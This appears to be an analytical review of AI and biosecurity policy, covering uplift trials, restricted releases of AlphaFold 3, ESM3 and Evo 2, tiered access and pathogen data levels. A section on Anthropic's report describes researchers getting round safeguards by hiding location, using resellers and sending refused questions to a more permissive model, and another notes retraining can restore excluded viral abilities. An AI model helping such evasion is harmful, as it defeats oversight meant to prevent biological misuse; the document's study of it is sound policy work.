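The missing citations were mainly from inventions filed three to four years after the original, and the gap faded for later ones. Inventors seem to have gone a few years without building on the secret work and then returned to it. The loss was detectable only for patents from companies and inventors without government war-research contracts. Contractors could ask permission to share an invention, especially with military suppliers.

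The effects on companies lasted longer. Companies with a high share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, through at least 1960, and small companies reacted most. Patent records cannot show whether a company had stopped inventing, moved to another field or kept its later inventions as trade secrets. Gross favours the explanation that companies changed their research, because if they had only changed how they protected inventions, he would expect large companies to react most.

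### How far the results apply to AI safeguards

Most of the burden of the pathogen rules has no counterpart in AI. A laboratory that studies live anthrax has to store it behind walls and guards, but if a chatbot refuses a scientist's question, the scientist can open a textbook, ask a colleague or try another model. The two- to fivefold figure is doubtful even for anthrax and should not be used as an estimate for AI. The closest similarity is the wait for clearance, which scientists would face again if an AI developer took months to vet users.

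The mouse and gene studies are more useful because the restrictions were largely licensing terms and negotiations. They suggest that moderate obstacles can deter much research, particularly by newcomers and in unusual directions. A vetting scheme that favours people with established laboratories and long publication records might exclude the same kinds of researchers. I would trust the studies' pattern of who is deterred more than any percentage they report, because patents and licences, unlike most AI safeguards, govern who may profit from a discovery.

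The secrecy orders had the same purpose as many AI restrictions, but they stopped inventors from disclosing their own work, so they are a better guide to the effects of withholding papers and data than to the effects of AI systems refusing to answer questions. Contractors may have avoided the loss because they had a way to get permission, which gives some support to managed access. But they also had the government as a customer, and that could explain the difference.

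In all these cases, researchers lost access to a particular organism, sequence or invention. An AI refusal more often takes away a faster way to do something researchers could already do. The loss may be small for a specialist with good alternatives and large for a student without them.

### The difficulty of measuring prevented harm

These studies mostly measure the harms of restrictions, and none counts the attacks that restrictions may have prevented. According to Morse, laboratories under the pathogen rules filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. The 3,412 transfers included one confirmed loss, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed the package.

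Thefts may have been rare even without the rules, so the rules may not explain this good record. Suppose someone would steal a dangerous pathogen once every 20 years on average without the rules, and once every 40 years with them. The chance of no theft in seven years would be about 70% without the rules and 84% with them. Seven years with no theft is therefore very weak evidence that the rules halved the danger.

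The registration system would have seriously hindered the man who ordered plague bacteria in 1995. It would have done less to stop the sender of the anthrax letters, because the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, where someone may have had authorised access. The government later added checks on staff who work with the most dangerous agents. Many of the listed pathogens also occur in nature, where a person with some microbiological training could isolate them without access to a registered laboratory.

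Gross came closest to measuring a benefit of secrecy. He tracked words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that they did not become unusually common in other patents and books until 1945, when most secrecy orders ended. Secrecy apparently kept the technology out of print, but this does not show whether it also kept the technology from Germany or Japan. Spies do not depend on published patents, and an enemy that learned of an invention might not have been able to build it.

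The costs are easier to study, but only if someone collects the right data. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) proposed a framework for estimating the indirect costs of a biosecurity policy before it takes effect and for deciding what data to collect afterwards. Even with good cost data, a government cannot observe how much harm a rule prevented, so it may have to ask how much the rule would need to prevent to be worthwhile.

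## Experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

The argument for restricting AI in biology rests largely on uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do dangerous work. Researchers can measure uplift in an experiment, unlike the number of attacks prevented. In the most realistic test so far, AI gave novices in a laboratory no significant advantage, although models of the same generation outscored specialists on written tests.

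### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

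The work resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders, but Active Site had registered the main outcome in advance, so nobody could switch to a more favorable one later.

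Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did. That difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison leaves out everyone who gave up, and AI may have influenced who did.

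Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each. The AI group did better at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage shows up many times. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even though no more of them finished within eight weeks.

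### What the result can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the result substantially. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or more than doubling it.

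The trial was imprecise because the work proved harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that a trial of this size would probably have detected. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result does provide evidence against very large effects. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the upper limit of 2.62 gives about 17%, so a quarter of such novices would be unlikely to finish with these models' help.

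Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one but applies to a typical task, not the whole sequence. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. The best guess is that AI helped modestly, but it may not have helped at all.

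These averages are also a poor measure of rare successes. If AI raised the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a trial with 153 people would almost certainly show no difference, yet the change could matter greatly if many people tried. On the other hand, finishing the tasks did not show that participants could make a dangerous virus, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they also had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, limits that a real attacker would not face.

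The result surprised the experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

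After learning the real figures, the forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without would have raised their original estimate to 0.7%. They therefore expected even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only about double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because so much else has to happen first.

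### Better on paper than at the bench

Models do much better on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and the latest models scored 55% to 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices in the laboratory trial could use o3, but no more of them finished than in the control group.

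*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed people who had only the internet on computer-based tasks, and sometimes outperformed experts. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but people also seem to get much less out of a model than it can do alone.

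One likely reason is that experts write the test questions, so the questions use the right terms and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention and may not recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Another reason is that some skills are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

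Better models will give fewer wrong answers but will not give users manual practice, so it matters which explanation is right. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at how people chose which pieces to join in the DNA task, a step that needs no manual skill. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded, so the manual work appeared to be the difficulty. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count (21%).

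Bad advice was therefore probably part of the problem, but the others would not necessarily have reached 41% with good advice, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift, but they tested only the models' advice, not what novices could do with it.

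The newest models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a certain point and asked each agent to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had knowledge they had failed to use. The test is small, ran each task only once, and marked answers against what the laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the best choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) notes that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguous pictures and failed experiments of ordinary laboratory work.

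### The sceptics and the age of the evidence

Before the trial, sceptics already thought the evidence was too weak to support the alarm. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed studies of chatbots and specialised biological tools. They found many of the studies speculative or poor in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The National Academies reached a similar view of the specialised tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The tools could help design simple things such as toxins, but none could design a new virus from scratch, and producing anything they designed still required skilled laboratory work.

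The trial supports the sceptics on chatbots and novices, but later work casts doubt on their view of design. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the result is still some way from the danger the Academies had in mind. The criticism of weak methods also applies to studies that find little risk, since a poor study cannot show that a model is safe.

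The main reply to the sceptics is that developers replace their models faster than good trials can be completed. A member of the trial team writes in METR's article that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. He proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. This would mean accepting some risk until the next result. He considers that tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards, which isn't possible with open-weight models.

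After seeing the first trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, and may now have overcorrected.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to relying on inexperience as a safeguard at all, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But far more novices failed the other two core tasks than the designers had expected.

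A trial with novices also leaves out the people who may benefit most. People with training can ask better questions and spot many wrong answers, and they already have the manual skills. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists, or one with models from 2026. Trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab may have the money for such work. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so companies whose models the lab might test would provide much of its funding.

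### What developers report about their own models

Most evidence on 2026 models comes from the companies that make them, and most of it concerns written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and outside specialists tested an unreleased model. Participants with minimal scientific training planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used the model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. The researchers could therefore distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

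Some of the AI-assisted plans received ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore produce expert-looking text without helping people much more than searching would. An earlier RAND exercise, using models from summer 2023, also found no significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams with and without AI.

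Anthropic is more worried about people who already have training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. The company therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block many dual-use questions.

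These are the companies' findings about their own products, and nobody outside has reproduced them. A company could gain from understating a danger to release a model, or from overstating it to make the model look powerful. Being unable to rule out uplift is also a weaker finding than measuring it.

### Trained researchers who evaded the controls

The same report, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, though press coverage presented the cases as possible attempts to build such weapons. The scientists were in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and got access by hiding their location or going through resellers.

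The safeguards had some effect in two cases. In the first, a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus spread more easily. The researcher was using a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer later began sending a rival's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but could use only Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that these models had mostly given clerical help.

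The other three projects met little or no resistance. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it, partly because the research concerned weakening a virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes. Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds that might become drugs or poisons.

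The cases are weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic saw what the scientists asked, but had no comparison group to show what they would have done without Claude, and drafting a grant application quickly does not mean an experiment will succeed. Outsiders also cannot check the company's judgement that the work was worrying, because it withheld the institutions, countries and many technical details. The cases are better evidence that trained researchers want to use these models for dual-use work and may turn to another developer's model if one refuses.

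Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably determine a scientist's intentions, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, also wants to reserve such models for trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He argues that scientists in Russia, China and North Korea should have no access because those countries are still developing biological weapons. That would exclude many people with harmless projects. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

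## Biological AI models released in part: AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

The trials described so far mostly tested chatbots, which explain biology in words. Many biologists also use specialised models that work directly on proteins, DNA or small molecules. The developer of each of three prominent models restricted its release, its training data or both. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without releasing its code or the trained model. EvolutionaryScale kept the full version of its protein model ESM3 on its own servers and released a smaller version for free, trained without certain viruses. The Arc Institute released its DNA model Evo 2 openly, but also removed some viruses from the training data.

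### AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind shared the model's code in 2021, and other scientists used it to build simpler websites, run predictions in bulk and develop methods for particular kinds of protein. AlphaFold 3, developed by DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024. Within an hour, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, biologists were emailing each other to complain that they couldn't test the paper's claims.

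DeepMind offered a website for AlphaFold 3 instead of its code, along with pseudocode, which describes an algorithm's steps but cannot be run. Users of the website could submit 10 requests a day at first and 20 later, and they had to choose small molecules from a fixed list. The licence prohibited commercial use.

How much this mattered depended on the user. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could get a result from the website, but that people who develop new methods need to run large numbers of predictions. Outside researchers could not check some of the paper's claims. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues pointed out in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the paper claimed to make predictions for new drug-like molecules, which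 the website did not accept. Researchers also could not study where the model fails. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and his colleagues had done this for AlphaFold 2 by building a version they could retrain, and found that it could roughly predict one common protein structure after training only on another.

Dunbrack had repeatedly asked for the code during peer review but did not receive it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised manuscript before publication. He and nine other scientists wrote the open letter and submitted it on 14 May. More than 650 others had endorsed it within two days, and over 1,000 by the end of the month.

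By 16 May, DeepMind had promised on social media to release the model for academic use within six months. An opinion article in Undark objected that such a post was not binding and that the deadline was far away. DeepMind kept its promise, and Isomorphic Labs announced the release on 11 November 2024, just over six months after the paper. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights (trained parameters) were given only to academics who applied for them. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list of fellow scientists that approval took two to three days.

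### Safety and commercial reasons

In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers many factors when it decides whether authors must share code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general practice and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was too dangerous to share.

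DeepMind's account suggests otherwise. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly told journalists that the two companies behind AlphaFold 3 had asked over 50 specialists in AI safety, bioethics and biosecurity for advice, and had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and published knowledge make possible. DeepMind initially justified the website as a balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs, for itself and with pharmaceutical partners.

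The restrictions mostly fit the commercial explanation. A ban on commercial use hinders rival drug companies, which are unlikely to build biological weapons. The fixed list of small molecules is harder to interpret, because it would hinder someone designing a toxin as well as someone designing a competing drug. A restriction meant to make money may still reduce a danger, but its purpose affects when it should end. A developer that withholds a model for safety should release it once the risk looks small enough. DeepMind had apparently already concluded that it was, so the six-month delay is hard to explain on safety grounds alone.

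*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial on 22 May, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. The critics replied that companies may keep secrets but should not receive the credit of a peer-reviewed paper for claims that others cannot verify. AlQuraishi and Stephanie Wankowicz, who helped write the letter, complained of a double standard, since the journal expects academics to provide their code.

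The critics are right about verification, but *Nature*'s worry was reasonable too. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs has since announced a more capable drug design system, IsoDDE, and attributes its gains to data and methods that the company has not made public. Outsiders have no access to the company's latest models. The protest may not have caused this, since a company that sells drug discovery already has reason to keep its best tools private. Still, the case shows that pressure on a journal can open only the models that companies want to publish.

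Other groups worked on open substitutes. AlQuraishi's group began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode in spring 2024, although the letter had warned that this would take months and that the result might be impossible to confirm. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes the open counterpart, OpenFold3. AlphaFold 3's terms exclude commercial users, so it is unsurprising that the chair of OpenFold's executive committee works for a drug company, Psivant Therapeutics. By April 2026, OpenFold had released preview models along with all its training data, and scientists were widely using another open model, Boltz-2. Academics got access to AlphaFold 3 itself fairly soon, so the substitutes probably mattered more to companies.

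The delay may have harmed drug discovery less than the anger over it suggests. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who signed the open letter, cautioned that a better structure does not lead directly to a drug and cannot show whether the drug will be toxic. The delay most clearly limited researchers' ability to check the model and build on it, the two things the signatories had asked for.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

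ESM3 and Evo 2 instead use data exclusion, which means their developers left selected data out of training so that the models would not learn the related abilities. Such models learn the patterns that biology tends to follow from very large collections of natural sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. A model trained on few sequences from a group of viruses has little basis for predicting how those viruses behave.

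Excluding viral data from training seems to have worked as intended. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, reports that ESM3 did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins. It reports a similar decline for Evo 2, whose developers withheld data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The essay gives no percentages, and no scores for tasks involving bacteria or human genes. Exclusion should affect those tasks less, because most of the relevant sequences stayed in the training data, but confirming this would require a comparison on those tasks.

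Some of the weakness on viruses may have causes other than the exclusion of data. Teran notes that large biological models in general still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and that specialised tools still outperform them on specific tasks. If so, withholding the data hinders both attackers and virologists less than the decline in scores implies, since either could use a specialised tool.

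Legitimate research on the excluded viruses loses the most. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, explain that predictions of how deadly a new virus is, or how readily it spreads among people, can guide vaccine development but could also help someone design a harmful variant. Antiviral research has the same problem, since drug developers want to know how a virus might change to escape treatment. A filter as broad as Evo 2's also affects people who study crop diseases or animal vaccines. It would presumably also remove the adeno-associated viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells.

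Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* and Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* both acknowledge that later training can restore some of the excluded ability in a model that anyone can download. This supports Lynda Stuart's objection at the National Academies workshop that a determined attacker can retrain the model. A well-equipped virology group may also be able to recover what it needs. The exclusion is more likely to stop people without the skills or the computers, and nearly all of them are harmless. The malicious ones would still have to make whatever they designed, and most novices in the laboratory trial failed at that stage even with a harmless virus.

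Exclusion may protect more against someone who has laboratory skills but knows little about AI, though this advantage could shrink. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems can already choose and operate some biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. It also lists circumventing the tools' safeguards as a possible danger.

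For these reasons, I expect excluding data from training to be most useful when that data is hard to find elsewhere, which is one argument for limits on the data itself. Much of the existing data is widely available to scientists. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that requires registration.

Leaving some viruses out of a model's training data still affects fewer scientists than DeepMind's initial restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which applied to researchers in every field. A botanist or a bacteriologist can download Evo 2, test its developers' claims and adapt it, and may never notice the missing viruses. If a developer would otherwise keep the whole model private, excluding a few groups of viruses is the smaller loss to open science. But if it would otherwise have released everything, the exclusion makes the model less useful to virologists,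 and a skilled attacker may be able to undo the safeguard.

### How many biological tools have safeguards

Few other developers of biological models take similar measures. The most familiar figure is that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) cites it from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it probably originated with the research institute Epoch AI. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* described the institute's database of more than 360 models and reported that under 3% had safeguards.

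Epoch AI has since counted 1,196 models, nearly all released after September 2024, and found documented safeguards in 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards are general systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the database includes because people use them for biology. Only 1.4% of the specialised models, or roughly 17, have documented safeguards. About six of those filter their training data, as ESM3 and Evo 2 do.

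These percentages are easy to misinterpret. A tool without safeguards is not necessarily dangerous, and Carter and Butchello stress that many biological tools add little to the risk of misuse. Epoch AI also counts only documented safeguards. It used a language model to search developers' papers for them, then checked by hand every entry where the search found one. This should catch false positives, but not safeguards that a paper omits or the search missed. The public version of the database leaves out the details on safeguards, which researchers can request if they have a legitimate interest.

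The Global Risk Index, produced by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a better guide to the danger. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that the project identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It scored each on what it could be misused for and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "red" (high concern), 15 as "amber" (needing a closer look) and 29 as requiring no immediate action.

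Eight of the 13 red tools are open source, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The more precise-sounding claim that 61.5% of high-risk tools are fully open comes from this count. With only 13 tools, reclassifying one would change the figure by almost eight percentage points. The comparison is also partly circular if availability raises a tool's score, because open tools would then be more likely to count as high-risk.

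Still, eight open tools of high concern would be serious even if they were a small share. People can keep the copies they already have, so any new restriction would mainly affect later versions and newer tools.

### NTI's proposal for managed access

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested data exclusion and a shared platform where only legitimate users could run biological models. Carter and Butchello developed the platform idea into a detailed framework in January 2026, after interviews with tool developers, funders and other experts.

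Their framework makes access depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. It requires lighter checks for people who send requests to the developer's server through an application programming interface (API), because the developer keeps the model and can watch for suspicious use.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
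| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

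At level 2, the developer might ask for an institutional email address and some evidence of affiliation. At level 3, the developer would also call the applicant or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to science. A level 4 applicant would have to document the project, for instance with a grant. Even these checks are lighter than the ones DNA manufacturers often make before they fill a high-risk order.

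Carter and Butchello do not assign AlphaFold 3 a level, but it closely resembles their example for level 1. If it belongs there, anyone, including companies, could have the full model under their biosecurity framework, which is more than DeepMind still allows. It might belong at a higher level, because they count the ability to work across many organisms as a risk factor. ESM3 and Evo 2 look more like level 2, so users might have to provide some identification before downloading them, unless leaving viruses out of the training data reduces the models' risk enough for level 1.

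In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also propose checking users, with a three-tier system inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filtering keywords or screening a model's output suits biology badly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Checking users avoids that problem but requires someone to decide who counts as a scientist.

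That decision could easily go against people with few resources. Rosetta Commons, a community of protein-modelling researchers, reports the concern that badly designed safeguards would hold back scientists in poorer settings, who rely on open software to study and counter disease. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new ones and those in the Global South, and that scientists abroad may distrust a platform run by the US government. One added that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

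NTI responds that an open model is of little use to a laboratory that lacks the computers or expertise to run it. A hosted version could serve more people if it is free or cheap and if a person, as well as an automated check, considers unusual applicants. This argument is persuasive for scientists who only want a prediction, but less so for those who want to examine or change the model, as the AlphaFold 3 website showed. Some APIs let users train a model further on their own data, but scientists who want to study the weights still need a copy of them.

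Somebody would also have to pay for the servers and the staff who vet users. Universities produce the large majority of publicly documented biological models, and a laboratory whose students leave every few years may struggle to run an access scheme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by someone who sits on promotion committees, adds that it took years to persuade such committees to value open software, and that most would give little credit for a managed release. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but would not earn researchers more credit towards promotion.

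Most journals require authors to share their tools, so several of NTI's interviewees had to negotiate exceptions. After AlphaFold 3, scientists have reason to suspect that such an exception protects a company's profits. A journal could reduce that suspicion by stating the specific risk and giving reviewers the full model in confidence, but *Nature* did neither for AlphaFold 3.

NTI's scheme is still mostly a plan. In early 2026, Yassif wrote for NTI that the next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and build a platform to demonstrate how access would work.

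## Proposed limits on pathogen data used to train AI

A developer who leaves viruses out of a model's training data cannot stop someone else from adding them later if the data are freely available. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, argued for such restrictions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), released the same month, proposes a detailed scheme that sorts data into five "biosecurity data levels". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has a comparable rule for human genetic data.

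### The case for restricting data

The proposal assumes that a biological model's capabilities depend closely on its training data. ESM3 and Evo 2 support this, since both did worse on virus-related tasks without viral data. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors also tested the effect of adding viral data, by training Evo 2 further on genetic sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting unseen sequences of this kind and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This result also supports the assumption, but the added training partly undid the developers' precaution of excluding viral data.

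In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of both papers, says she would rather restrict data than models. Academics who build biological models usually publish them, and she doubts that anyone could secure the models without losing the benefits of that openness. The most worrying data come from experiments on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. These experiments require money, expertise and a laboratory, so few groups produce such data, and a rule would need to cover only those groups.

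Pannu worries mainly about small groups and individuals. She thinks a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a government, which could not easily protect its own population from it. She expects even minor barriers to help, because people can now download this pathogen data anonymously. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, she says legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post the data "where no one can track who downloads it."

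Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which overstates its support. According to the *Science* article's abstract, they endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology, which called for a system to control access to data. A much smaller group later proposed the framework's five levels.

### The five levels

A data set's level depends on what a model could learn from it.

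| Level | What a model could learn | Who may use the data | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users | Access records, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden identifiers in the data |
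| 3 | Traits that make viruses more dangerous to people | Users with approval for a stated purpose | A trusted research environment with close monitoring |
| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and fuller records |

The name echoes the biosafety levels that determine precautions in laboratories, but the two scales are independent.

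Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would be at level 0, though nobody keeps a count. She thinks the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, many of which probably limit access already. She knows less about what private companies produce. Even if the 99% figure is right, it is a poor measure of how the limits would affect a single field. Biologists produce so much data on people, crops and bacteria that the remaining 1% could include most of what a specialist in human viruses needs.

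The rules would apply only to newly created data. Nobody can recall a data set that people have already copied, and exempting old data spares the work that depends on them. But the exemption limits the protection. The researchers who retrained Evo 2 used existing sequences, so the rules would not have stopped them. The benefit depends on future data being much more informative than what is already public. That is plausible, because Pannu describes today's biological data as messy and wants robotic laboratories to generate them far more systematically.

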